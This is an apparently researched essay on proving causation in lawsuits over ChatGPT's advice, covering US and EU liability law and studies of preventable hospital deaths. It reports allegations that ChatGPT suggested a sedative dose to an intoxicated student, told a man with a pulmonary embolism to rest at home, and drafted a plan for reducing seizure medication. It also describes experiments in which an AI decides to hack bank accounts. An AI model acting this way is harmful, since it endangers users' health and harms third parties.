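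In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day, and Florida had already sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, say the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. A state that accuses a company of misleading consumers does not ordinarily have to prove that the product caused any particular death, so these suits may be decided without settling that question for families.

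Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in Lebanon, filed one of four new private suits in the same week. In December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) still treated OpenAI's legal responsibility as an open question. The Garcia, Soelberg and coordination rulings let claims proceed or organised them, but none decided causation.

### Advice about drugs and illness

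Other claimants say that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice. Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student at the University of California, Merced, died of an accidental overdose in May 2025. The Star's *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy* (2026) reports that ChatGPT at first refused to answer his questions about using illicit drugs safely and told him to see a medical professional, but became more willing to answer over time. On his last night, after drinking and taking a high dose of a herbal supplement, he asked whether a sedative would ease his nausea. ChatGPT warned him that the mixture might be unsafe, but suggested a dose in case he took it anyway.

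His mother and her husband sued in May 2026, alleging wrongful death and the unauthorised practice of medicine. They also allege that ChatGPT failed to warn him about lethal combinations, according to Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026). OpenAI can point to the warning in the last conversation. But a warning followed by a dose may suggest that the danger is manageable.

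The family's natural baseline is the chatbot that Nelson first used, which refused and referred him to a professional. With that baseline, they need to show that he took the sedative because of the answer and would have survived without it. They could also argue that months of earlier advice led him to take the other substances. If the baseline is no AI at all, OpenAI could argue that he was already interested in drugs and would have experimented anyway. OpenAI did not address this in its public reply. It said that the version he used is no longer available and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care.

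The case most like that of the man with the fever is Scott Winters's. Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI in July 2026 after spending months asking ChatGPT about dizziness and unstable blood pressure. According to Quartz (2026), he alleges that ChatGPT told him to rest at home in a recliner and to see a professional only after another eight to ten episodes. He had a pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lungs, and survived. FindLaw quotes him as saying that ChatGPT had wrongly attributed his symptoms to something else for six weeks.

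FindLaw also describes a second theory, that the resting itself caused the embolism. One of Winters's doctors allegedly blamed the long periods without moving. The two theories need different evidence. If the advice delayed his treatment, the baseline is an answer that sent him to a doctor, and he has to show that earlier treatment would have reduced the harm. If the advice caused the embolism, the baseline can be no AI at all, provided that he would otherwise have kept moving. Both theories could be true if resting caused the embolism and later answers delayed its discovery. Winters also says that he lost his job, his ministry and his home, and he would have to connect each loss to the advice.

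According to MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him*, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that nobody should use it as a substitute for one. The spokesperson was implicitly comparing Winters with a user who ignores the chatbot and sees a doctor. That comparison may count against Winters if a jury thinks he relied on ChatGPT unreasonably. But the advice invited his decision to rest at home, so it is hard to treat that decision as an independent act that broke the chain of causation. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes another new case that raises the same issue, in which parents say ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that controlled their daughter's seizures.

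### Shootings

When a user harms other people, the intervening act is a crime and the victims had no part in the conversation. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Phoenix Ikner, the student charged with the murders, has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors say ChatGPT gave him practical advice about the attack. Vandana Joshi, whose husband was killed in the shooting, sued OpenAI in May 2026.

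Joshi argues that OpenAI should have designed ChatGPT to let someone know that police might need to investigate, according to PBS. She is therefore comparing ChatGPT with a chatbot that raises an alarm. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune (2026), that ChatGPT had only given factual answers that were widely available online and had not encouraged anything illegal. The spokesperson is in effect comparing ChatGPT with a web search. That may answer a complaint about the information ChatGPT gave, but it doesn't answer the complaint that nobody raised the alarm.

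OpenAI has also asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the shooting. It argues, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. American law generally imposes no duty to stop strangers from committing crimes. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. An AI company can argue that it is not a therapist, and that questions about a place or a weapon are less explicit than a threat.

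Foreseeability is easier to argue for the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. According to Michigan Public (2026), families there have filed seven suits alleging that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and failed to report her. If so, the company had at least some warning. But because the families argue that OpenAI should have alerted the authorities, they must also show what the police would have done with a report and that this would have prevented the attack.

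### How lay people divide the causation

American juries often decide both factual and proximate cause, so it matters how ordinary people judge a causal chain that includes both an AI system and a human. Carro and Lagnado tested this in five online experiments about hacked bank accounts, with British and American participants. Participants rated cause, blame, foreseeability, and how likely the loss would have been without each actor. The table compares the average causal ratings when a user orders the hacking with those from three other versions of the scenario.

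| What happened | Human as cause | AI as cause |
|---|---|---|
| User asks the AI to make money; the AI decides to hack bank accounts | 42 | 80 |
| User orders the AI to hack bank accounts; it does | 82 | 62 |
| AI tells a person to hack bank accounts; the person does | 83 | 57 |
| AI tells a person to make money; the person decides to hack bank accounts | 92 | 25 |

The last two versions are the closest to advice because the AI speaks and a person acts. In both, participants rated the person as the greater cause, which is encouraging for a company that blames its user. But they rated the AI's causal role more than twice as high when the AI had specified the crime as when it had only suggested making money. Jurors may similarly distinguish between a chatbot that gave detailed instructions and one that only encouraged someone in general terms.

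When the AI had specified the crime, participants again thought the loss would have been about as unlikely without the AI as without the person, but they rated the person as the greater cause. A jury that reasons this way might find that a chatbot's advice passes the but-for test, yet still reject the claim on proximate cause or assign most of the fault to the user.

Another experiment added the AI's developer to scenarios in which the AI did the hacking. In one, the company knew from its tests that the AI could attack banks and released it anyway. In the other, it had skipped the tests. Participants gave the developer a causal rating of about 80 in both. Adding the developer left the AI's ratings largely unchanged but lowered the user's, and the drop was significant when the company had skipped the tests. This is less encouraging for companies, since jurors in a real trial will hear a lot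 about how the company tested its product.

Causal ratings also depended on how the story described the AI. When it divided the AI into a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out, the rating of a user who had only asked for money fell from 51 to 25, even though the user had done the same thing. Lawyers might therefore influence a jury by how many steps they describe between the conversation and the harm.

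These experiments are a better guide to the shooting cases than to the others because they involve deliberate theft from strangers. Carro and Lagnado found that participants put more weight on whichever actor intended the harm, but neither Winters nor the chatbot intended to harm anyone. No version of the experiments involved a user who was ill, young or suicidal. The participants also gave their ratings without hearing evidence, receiving a judge's instructions or discussing the case with other jurors.

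### How strong is the defence?

The company's argument is strongest when the user was already at risk, made a choice that nobody else controlled, and ignored repeated warnings. In the New York Times article that The Star republished, Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, says it is impossible in most of these cases to "reverse-engineer a single cause". He is probably right, but a family can concede that illness contributed to a death and still argue that the death would not have happened without the chatbot.

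A user's earlier risk can count for or against the family's claim, depending on how the risks combine. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 ordinary users dies in a given year, compared with 10 in 10,000 users who have a history of illness. If a fault in the chatbot doubles both rates, and there is no confounding, at least half of the deaths in each group would not have happened without it. The history does not weaken the causal claim, and the fault causes ten times as many extra deaths among vulnerable users as among the same number of ordinary users. But if the fault adds one death per 10,000 in each group, it may account for only one in eleven deaths among vulnerable users, which makes the company's argument much stronger. A record of earlier suicidal thoughts does not show which case is closer to the truth.

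The family's reply on proximate cause is more convincing. Many people confide in chatbots when they are ill, lonely or in crisis, so a company should expect vulnerable users. Tort law also has a long-standing rule that defendants must take their victims as they find them. A careless driver who hits someone with brittle bones pays for all the fractures, even if a healthier person would only have been bruised. The rule concerns how much harm the defendant must pay for, so it does not help a family prove that the advice caused a death. But it means that worsening an existing condition counts as causing harm.

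The argument from free choice depends on what the user knew. It is weakest when the advice was false and the user believed it, as Winters alleges. It is stronger for Nelson, who received at least one warning, although he may have relied on the suggested dose. For a suicide, it depends largely on whether the person could still control the impulse and whether the company had a duty to guard against it. A teenager whose messages the company has already flagged differs greatly from the informed adult whom Hart and Honoré had in mind. In the shooting cases, the choice was a deliberate crime, so the victims' families need to show that the company had a duty to prevent it.

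California juries can divide fault between the company and the user by percentage, and the user's share reduces the damages without cancelling them. If a jury found that a death had caused £500,000 of loss and that the user was 40 per cent at fault, the family would receive £300,000. In many other states, a claimant who bears more than half of the fault recovers nothing, so the same evidence about the user's choices could defeat the claim.

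## Who has to prove the causal link, and with what evidence?

Suppose the man with the fever was already confused when he asked the chatbot, and cancelled a taxi a minute after it replied, so nobody doubts why he stayed at home. On the earlier figures for confused patients, the probability that waiting killed him is between 25 and 92 per cent. Because that range includes probabilities below and above 50 per cent, the evidence doesn't show whether the delay probably caused his death. The family therefore loses if it has the burden of proving that it did, and the company loses if it has the burden of proving that it did not.

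The claimant normally has the burden of proving what would have happened that night without the AI's advice. The company holds much of the evidence. The user's family may find the conversation on his phone, but only the company knows which version of the model answered, what instructions it was running under, how it had done in safety tests and what it told other people with the same symptoms.

American claimants can obtain much of this through discovery, which requires each side to hand over relevant material before trial. In November 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations to news organisations that were suing it over copyright. A similar order in a medical advice case would let experts count how often a model told people with signs of sepsis to wait. Many European courts have lacked a comparable power, but the European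 Union is now changing that.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law, makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products, including software, even if they were careful. The adopted text, *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), opens with recitals, which guide interpretation but are not binding. Under these recitals, software that people use over the internet also counts as a product, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

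The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so a tenant who missed a court deadline because of a chatbot would have to sue under other rules.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A chatbot released earlier may be covered once it receives a substantial software update, because the recitals treat such an update as a new release. Which law applies could therefore depend on the company's record of model versions.

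Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December, and many were behind schedule. In late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, while five countries, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. Austria had only a ministry draft on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). A directive binds states, not companies, so a family in a country that misses the deadline would have to rely on the old law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

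### Disclosure

Under the directive, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The order can also cover documents the company must create by compiling its records, and the court can require the company to present the evidence in a form people can understand. The man's family, for example, could receive a summary of how the model answered similar questions, and not only the test files.

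If the company shows that it needs evidence to defend itself, the family also has to disclose what it holds, which could include the ten o'clock text message.

Wagner (2026) notes in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme*, written evidence to a German parliamentary committee, that the German bill gave claimants no right to disclosure before they sue, and none against third parties. A family that sues only the firm behind a health app could not use the bill's disclosure rule to get records from the separate company that built the model.

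### When a court presumes a defect or a causal link

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But the directive contains five presumptions that can replace part of that proof, and the company can rebut each of them. The directive does not specify what a rebuttal must contain, so the last column gives examples for the fever case.

| Trigger | What the court presumes | How the company might rebut it |
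|---|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | Tests showing that this version reliably sent people with such symptoms to hospital |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | Evidence that the breach did not make the answers less safe |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the harm | Defect | Evidence that the answer was reasonable given what he had typed |
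| The product is defective and the harm is of a kind typically consistent with the defect | Causal link | The ten o'clock text, or medical evidence that treatment would have come too late |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | Evidence that proof was not so difficult, or that something else probably caused the death |

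The malfunction rule doesn't help the family prove causation, because it applies only once they have proved that the malfunction caused the death. The rule about typical harm is much more useful. Suppose a court finds the chatbot defective because it tells people with signs of sepsis to wait. Death from untreated sepsis is the kind of harm such a defect would produce, so the court would presume the whole causal link, including the behavioural link.

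The article requires only that the harm be typically consistent with the defect. The company might object that the recitals describe this as harm the defect "typically" causes, judged mainly by similar cases. On the figures for the wider group, the advice causes at most half of the deaths that follow it. But the article takes precedence over the recitals, and its test is easier to satisfy.

The outcome of the confused man's case could depend on how strong the company's rebuttal must be. If the company only has to raise a serious doubt, it can point out that delay may account for as few as 25 per cent of such deaths. If it has to prove that the delay probably made no difference, it will fail, because the figure could be as high as 92 per cent.

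According to the recitals, national courts often demand a high degree of probability, but claimants who qualify under the excessive difficulty rule should have to show only that the defect is a "likely" cause. This greatly lowers the standard of proof in countries where judges must normally be close to certain, but it may change little in Ireland, where the balance of probabilities already applies. A family that can show only a 30 to 50 per cent probability that the advice caused the harm has hardly shown that it was a likely cause. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that would make excessive difficulty easier to establish, but Reed Smith doubts whether the directive allows it.

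The recitals give machine learning and complicated medical links as examples of difficulty, and a claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works to rely on them. Whether prompt antibiotics would have saved a particular patient could qualify as a difficulty of this kind. Whether he would have gone to hospital is less clearly a technical question, and the company can argue that it is hard to answer because he died, not because of its software.

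European judges had already made such claims somewhat easier to prove. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes a 2015 ruling that a pacemaker can count as defective if it belongs to a group with an unusually high failure rate, even without proof that the patient's own device was faulty. In 2017 the same court let national judges use serious, specific and consistent evidence to infer that a vaccine had caused an illness, although there was no scientific consensus.

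Under the directive, a company could not use its terms of service to avoid liability, and a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe. If a nurse had also given careless advice, that would not reduce the company's liability. However, a court may reduce or refuse damages if the user was at fault.

### Is a bad answer a defective product?

All of this helps the family only if the directive covers what the chatbot wrote. In 2016 an Austrian newspaper advised readers with rheumatic pain to apply grated horseradish for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, because the advice was a service and the newspaper was only the medium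 for it. The reader could still try to sue for negligence.

The court was applying the old directive, but a recital to the new one states that information is not a product. Wagner concludes that a chatbot giving equally bad medical advice would fall outside product liability, even if someone were injured. He thinks this is right, because a test for product defects is poorly suited to weighing freedom of information against other rights.

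The opposite view is that a chatbot produces its advice, whereas a newspaper only carries it. *European Product Liability for AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (van Staalduinen, 2024) makes this argument about software that advises doctors, using the 2022 draft of the directive. It compares such software with smoke alarms, which product liability plainly covers even though they also work by informing people. MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* raises another possibility, that an AI model is a "related service" on which a product depends, like live traffic data in a navigation system.

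The view that the directive covers chatbot advice seems stronger. The recital's examples of information are media files, e-books and source code, which have the same content whoever opens them. A chatbot's answer comes from running software, and according to the same recital, software can cause damage when it runs. If nothing an AI system writes could make it a defective product, the directive would cover very little of what a chatbot does. But the wording also allows Wagner's reading, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

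If the directive does not apply, the man's family has to prove negligence and loses the presumptions. In Germany it would apparently also lose the new right to disclosure, since Wagner complains that this right does not extend to ordinary negligence claims.

### The AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who sue over AI for negligence. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists three things that a claimant would have had to show:

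1. The defendant broke a relevant legal duty.
2. This fault was reasonably likely to have influenced what the AI system produced or failed to produce.
3. That output, or the lack of one, led to the damage.

The court would then have presumed that the fault caused the output unless the defendant disproved it. *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes an exception for defendants who could show that the claimant was able to prove the link without the presumption.

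This would have done little to help the man's family. The presumption covered only the link between the company's carelessness and the chatbot's answer, for example between skipped safety tests and the advice to wait. The family would still have had to prove that the answer led to his death, which requires both the behavioural and the outcome link. Van Staalduinen also notes that a recital excluded harm from systems that only advise a clinician. A company would probably have argued that this exclusion also applied when a user acted on a chatbot's advice.

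The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). When the European Parliament debated AI in October 2026, Socialist and Green members called for new liability legislation, and a leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act was enough. A new proposal will not solve the main problem in cases about advice unless it covers the causal link between the AI's answer and the harm.

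### The United States

Some American states presume that a user would have heeded an adequate warning, and this "heeding presumption" covers the behavioural link. The Texas Supreme Court adopted it in 1972 but allowed manufacturers to rebut it with evidence that the user would have ignored any warning, for example because they were drunk or careless.

The man's family could use the presumption if they claimed the chatbot never mentioned that fast breathing with a fever can be a sign of sepsis. The court would presume that he would have acted on a warning, but the family would still have to prove that hospital treatment would have saved him. The presumption is weaker if the user had already ignored warnings from the chatbot.

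Many of the chatbot lawsuits are in California, where courts have been unwilling to apply the presumption. In *Motus v. Pfizer*, a widow argued that Pfizer should have warned of a risk of suicide from its antidepressant. A federal judge declined to presume that her husband's doctor would have heeded such a warning. She lost because the doctor had not read the warnings Pfizer did supply, so she could not show that a better one would have changed his decision.

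Claimants also need expert witnesses on general causation. Federal judges must check that an expert's methods are reliable before a jury hears the testimony. The US Supreme Court set out this duty in 1993, in an earlier stage of the Bendectin case. Since December 2023, the federal rule has expressly required the side calling the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets the standard. California judges can likewise exclude speculative expert opinions.

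Excluding an expert can end many cases at once. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of an expert who linked the antidepressant Zoloft to heart defects in babies, a ruling that had defeated hundreds of claims. The man's family would have little to fear at this stage, because it is well established that delayed treatment for sepsis can kill. The risk is greater for families who say that months of conversation with an AI worsened suicidal thoughts, since researchers cannot run a trial to test that.

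American courts have also been reluctant to treat information as a product. *Unsettled Law* (2024) explains that judges consider whether a book is readable rather than whether it is accurate, and questions whether that approach suits a system that adapts its answers to each user. The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court. A California law in force since January 2026 stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but expressly lets them dispute causation. Under that law, the claimant still has to prove causation.

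### Should the burden move?

The main argument for moving the burden of proof to the company is access to evidence. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) quotes an expert group's finding that tracing how an AI system turned its inputs into a particular output may be difficult, slow and expensive. The company is better placed to do that than a bereaved family. Moving the burden also gives companies a reason to test their products and keep good records. Under the ordinary rule, a company whose answers cause 60 of 200 deaths may pay for none of them.

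But a presumption can make a company liable for harm its advice didn't cause. If the advice caused between 60 and 100 of those 200 deaths and the company couldn't rebut the presumption in any case, it would pay for all 200, including 100 to 140 that would have happened anyway. German industry also objects to the cost of disclosure. DIHK's *Stellungnahme Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) warns that companies will have to prepare elaborate documentation to protect themselves against speculative requests for evidence.

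Companies might also respond by refusing to answer medical questions. Suppose 1,000 people with the man's symptoms would all wait until morning without advice. A chatbot sends 900 of them to hospital and wrongly tells 100 to wait. At the original death rates, 72 of the 900 and 20 of the 100 die, 92 in total. If the chatbot refuses to answer and everyone waits, 200 die, which is 108 more. But refusing could save the company from paying for 20 deaths, and few of the families of the additional 108 would think of suing. A refusal that persuades people to ring a nurse would do less harm.

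The argument from access to evidence is strongest for the defect, because the company has the tests, the model and the logs. It is weaker for the behavioural link, where the best evidence is often what is on the user's phone or what the family remembers. For the outcome link, the hospital usually knows more than either side. A court could therefore reasonably presume a defect when a company withholds its records, and still expect the family to produce some evidence that the man would have gone to hospital.

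## How reliably can medical reviewers tell whether an error caused a death?

Hospital records are often the best evidence of whether earlier treatment would have saved the man with the fever, but someone has to interpret them. Researchers have asked doctors to make such judgments for decades, mostly to find out how many patients die because of mistakes in hospital. These judgments are difficult because many of the patients in these studies were already seriously ill and might have died anyway, as he might have.

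### How a case review works

Researchers call the method retrospective case record review. It grew out of work on a no-fault insurance scheme for hospitals, according to NHS England's *Preventable Incidents, Survival and Mortality* (2021), a manual for reviewers. *The incidence and nature of in-hospital adverse events* describes how, in many studies, nurses first screen the records for warning signs such as an unplanned readmission, and doctors then examine the records the nurses pick out.

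One of the largest reviews is by Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*. They took 100 deaths at random from each of 34 English hospital trusts, organisations that run one or more hospitals. For each of the 3,400 deaths, a trained doctor went through these steps:

1. Read the whole record, including nurses' notes, drug charts and test results.
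2. Decide whether a problem in care contributed to the death. The problem could be something the staff did, something they failed to do, or an unexpected complication.
3. Decide whether the death was avoidable, given how ill the patient was.
4. If there was any sign that it was, rate how likely this was on a six-point scale and discuss the case with an expert reviewer.

Reviewers can reach different answers at the second and third steps. A clot-dissolving drug, correctly given after a heart attack, sometimes causes fatal bleeding in the brain. The treatment contributed to the death, but the staff did nothing wrong and the reviewers would not call the death avoidable.

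In the fourth step, the reviewer gives a preventability rating by estimating the chance that better care would have averted the death. This rating relies on the reviewer's overall judgment, whereas the scales for drug side effects add up points for set questions. Hogan and colleagues counted a death as avoidable if the rating was above 50 per cent, much as a civil court would. By that standard, 123 of the 3,400 deaths (3.6 per cent) were avoidable. The reviewers thought only four were definitely avoidable.

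The first 1,000 of these deaths, from 2009, came from an earlier study by Hogan, Healey and colleagues, *Preventable deaths due to problems in care in English acute hospitals*. Of those 1,000, 5.2 per cent met the threshold, compared with 3.0 per cent of the 2,400 deaths from 2012 and 2013. Better care may explain part of the fall. But the later reviewers also recorded more serious illness, probably noticed more orders not to resuscitate, and answered a slightly different question. Hogan and colleagues also suspected that doctors had become more reluctant to criticise each other.

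### How often reviewers agree

Two doctors reviewed 486 of the English deaths. Hogan and colleagues measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.45. If each doctor rates 3.6 per cent of deaths as probably avoidable, then when one doctor gives that rating, the other agrees slightly less than half the time.

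*The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* (Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues, 2017) covers all 480 deaths at a Canadian hospital over three months. A doctor and a nurse summarised each record separately, and another doctor combined the summaries. Four doctors, chosen at random from a group of 13, then rated how preventable each death was on a scale from 0 to 100. Four fifths of the ratings were 0, and 2.6 per cent were above 50. The reliability of the ratings was 0.14 for a single doctor and 0.68 for the average of four. Reliability here means the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the deaths.

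Averaging helps because the doctors' errors partly cancel out. If one review has reliability r, the usual formula for the average of k independent reviews is kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r). Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2016), in *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, found reliabilities of 0.22 to 0.27, and calculated that it takes 12 reviews to raise a reliability of 0.25 to 0.8. The two Canadian figures do not fit this formula. Starting from 0.14, the formula gives 0.39 for four reviews, well below the published 0.68, which probably overstates the reliability of a panel of four. Reaching 0.8 would take about 25 reviews.

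*Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* reports that doctors agree more readily on whether medical care injured a patient than on whether the injury was preventable. In a review of 23 studies, Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2019) found kappas, which measure agreement beyond chance, of 0.10 to 0.50 for the preventability of deaths. They estimate that at a kappa of 0.35, a hospital needs 8 to 17 reviews of a case before it responds with sanctions or changes to its procedures.

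Even perfect agreement would not show that the doctors were right, because nobody can observe what would have happened with better care. In a 2016 study, Manaseki-Holland and colleagues argue that the ratings can rank deaths from less to more preventable, but that there is no evidence that a rating of 60 corresponds to a real 60 per cent chance.

The question is also easy to misread. For the man with the fever, a doctor might subtract one death rate from the other and call his death 12 per cent preventable, although at least 60 per cent of the deaths among people who waited were preventable.

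### From 7,000 to 251,000 deaths a year

In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, estimated in *To Err Is Human* that medical errors kill between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in US hospitals. It extrapolated from two reviews of patient records, one from New York and one from Utah and Colorado. *How many deaths are due to medical error?* (2000) could not confirm either figure from the published research. The original studies had not defined a preventable injury or formally tested whether doctors agreed about preventability.

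In *Medical error*, Makary and Daniel (2016) estimated that medical error causes 251,454 deaths a year in the United States, which would make it the third leading cause of death. They took the average death rate from four studies, 0.71 per cent of admissions, and multiplied it by 35.4 million admissions. Three of the four studies had found only 35 such deaths between them.

According to *Estimating deaths due to medical error* (Shojania and Dixon-Woods, 2016), most of the studies behind such estimates were designed to count injuries and had no stated method for deciding whether an injury caused the death that followed. The paper gives the example of a patient in intensive care whose organs are failing because of sepsis. He gets a rash from an antibiotic that has given him an allergic reaction before. The staff change the drug, and a week later he dies of organ failure. The rash was preventable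 but probably did not cause his death.

Shojania and Dixon-Woods also point out that 251,454 would be about a third of all deaths in US hospitals. If the English rate of 3.6 per cent applied, the total would be about 25,000. PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, summarises a meta-analysis of eight studies that found a similar result.

| Source | What it counts | Deaths a year in US hospitals |
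|---|---|---|
| Makary and Daniel | Deaths linked to preventable injuries from care, mostly without a stated test of causation | 251,454 |
| Institute of Medicine | Deaths linked to preventable injuries from care in two earlier studies | 44,000 to 98,000 |
| Shojania and Dixon-Woods, using the English rate | Deaths that reviewers thought more likely than not avoidable | About 25,000 |
| Meta-analysis summarised by PSNet | Deaths that reviewers considered preventable | About 22,000 |
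| The same meta-analysis | Preventable deaths of patients who would otherwise have been expected to live more than three months | About 7,150 |

Makary and Daniel think their own figure is too low, because records omit many errors and the studies left out deaths outside hospital. Their critics partly accept the point about records. Shojania has estimated that about 5 per cent of deaths in US hospitals involve a missed diagnosis that might have changed the outcome if doctors had made it, and reviewers struggle to find these cases because few patients have autopsies. This difficulty matters for AI advice, because telling a man with sepsis that he has flu is much like missing a diagnosis.

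Patient advocates have defended an estimate of about 200,000 deaths. Medical Xpress (2017) quotes their argument that the healthcare industry, not patients, should have to produce the data showing whether care is safe. They add that even 25,000 deaths would mean about five a year in each hospital. Their argument is a good reason to demand better data, but it does not make the higher estimate more accurate. The lower totals are more credible as estimates of deaths caused by error, because the reviewers who produced them were at least asked about causation.

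### Would the patient have lived much longer?

In *Estimating hospital deaths due to medical errors* (2001), Hayward and Hofer studied what doctors mean when they call a death preventable. Fourteen specialists in general adult medicine reviewed 111 deaths at seven American veterans' hospitals, producing 383 reviews. They rated almost a quarter of the deaths as at least possibly preventable and 6 per cent as probably or definitely preventable, according to *Errors in the report on medical errors?* (2001). But Hayward and Hofer concluded that, with the best care, only 0.5 per cent of the patients would have lived another three months or more in good cognitive health.

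Prognosis explains only part of the fall from 6 to 0.5 per cent, because Hayward and Hofer also adjusted for inconsistency between reviewers. When Manaseki-Holland and colleagues, including Hofer, reanalysed the ratings, a similar adjustment alone left less than 1 per cent of deaths above the 50 per cent threshold, without considering how long the patients would have lived. Prognosis still matters a good deal. In the English study of deaths in 2009, Hogan and colleagues found that 60 per cent of the preventable deaths were of frail, elderly patients who probably had less than a year to live.

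Leape, who co-wrote the Institute of Medicine's report, replied in *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really?* (2001) that the study's objective was "ethically indefensible" because patients deserve the best care whatever their prognosis. He argued that hospitals investigate errors to protect the next patient, so it makes no difference whether the patient who died would otherwise have lived for three hours or three years.

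Leape also criticised the methods because elderly veterans are not typical patients, nearly half of the deaths had only one review, and the 0.5 per cent figure depended on about seven patients. He suspected that some reviewers wanted to show that errors were less deadly than people said. He noted that the 6 per cent figure was close to the 8 per cent in the New York study, which he had helped to lead, so newspapers could have reported that the new study confirmed the old one.

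Hayward replied that the study had begun long before the Institute's report appeared. In Patient Safety Alert's *New report confirms quality problems are extensive* (2001), he agreed that a short life expectancy does not make an error unimportant. He said that most of the errors were difficult decisions about very sick patients, and that reviewers often disagreed about the right decision.

Leape's objections to the sample are a good reason not to apply the 0.5 per cent figure to the whole country. His ethical objection is right about safety work but does not affect the causal question. If a chatbot tells a dying man to ignore a fever, its maker should correct the answer as urgently as if the man had been healthy, but a court putting a value on his death still needs to know how long he would otherwise have lived. A three-month cut-off leaves out people who died only weeks early, although courts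 can treat a hastened death as a harm.

### Rare cases and the 50 per cent threshold

In 2015 the British government planned to rank hospitals by reviewing 2,000 deaths a year. Abel and Lyratzopoulos objected in *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review* (2015) that counting a death as avoidable only when its rated chance of being avoidable is above 50 per cent discards most of the information in the ratings. If 100 deaths each had a 60 per cent chance of being avoidable, the threshold would count all 100, although only about 60 were avoidable. At a 20 per cent chance each, it would miss all of the roughly 20 avoidable deaths. The balance of probabilities standard has the same effect in civil cases.

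Abel and Lyratzopoulos recommend averaging the probabilities and multiplying by the number of deaths. This might not change the total much for the English data. If the five grades from "slight evidence" to "definitely avoidable" correspond to chances of 10, 30, 60, 85 and 100 per cent, the expected number of avoidable deaths is about 128, compared with the 123 that Hogan and colleagues counted. But if each of the other 3,061 deaths had even a 1 per cent chance of being avoidable, the expected number would rise by about 31.

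Kobewka and colleagues emphasise that reviewers' mistakes also inflate the count of avoidable deaths when such deaths are rare. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 deaths were avoidable. A reviewer recognises 32 of them but also mistakenly flags 5 per cent of the other 960, which is 48. The reviewer has judged 94 per cent of the deaths correctly but has counted 80 as avoidable, twice the true number, and most of those 80 were unavoidable.

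Kobewka and colleagues used a statistical model to allow for such mistakes. The model classed 8.4 per cent of the deaths as "possibly preventable". Any one reviewer still had a 50 per cent chance of rating a death in that group at 25 or less, so the researchers concluded that only some of these deaths were truly preventable.

### Knowing that the patient died

Reviewers know that the patient died, which can distort their judgment in two ways. They may think worse of a decision because it turned out badly (outcome bias), and they may think the death was more predictable than it was (hindsight bias).

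*Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (Plaum, Visser and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 191 Dutch doctors. Each doctor read four descriptions of emergency care and was randomly told that the patient had done well, that the patient had done badly, or nothing about the outcome. In a case of abdominal pain, 88 per cent of doctors who were told of a good outcome called the care adequate, compared with 84 per cent of those told nothing and only 44 per cent of those told of a bad outcome, although the care was identical.

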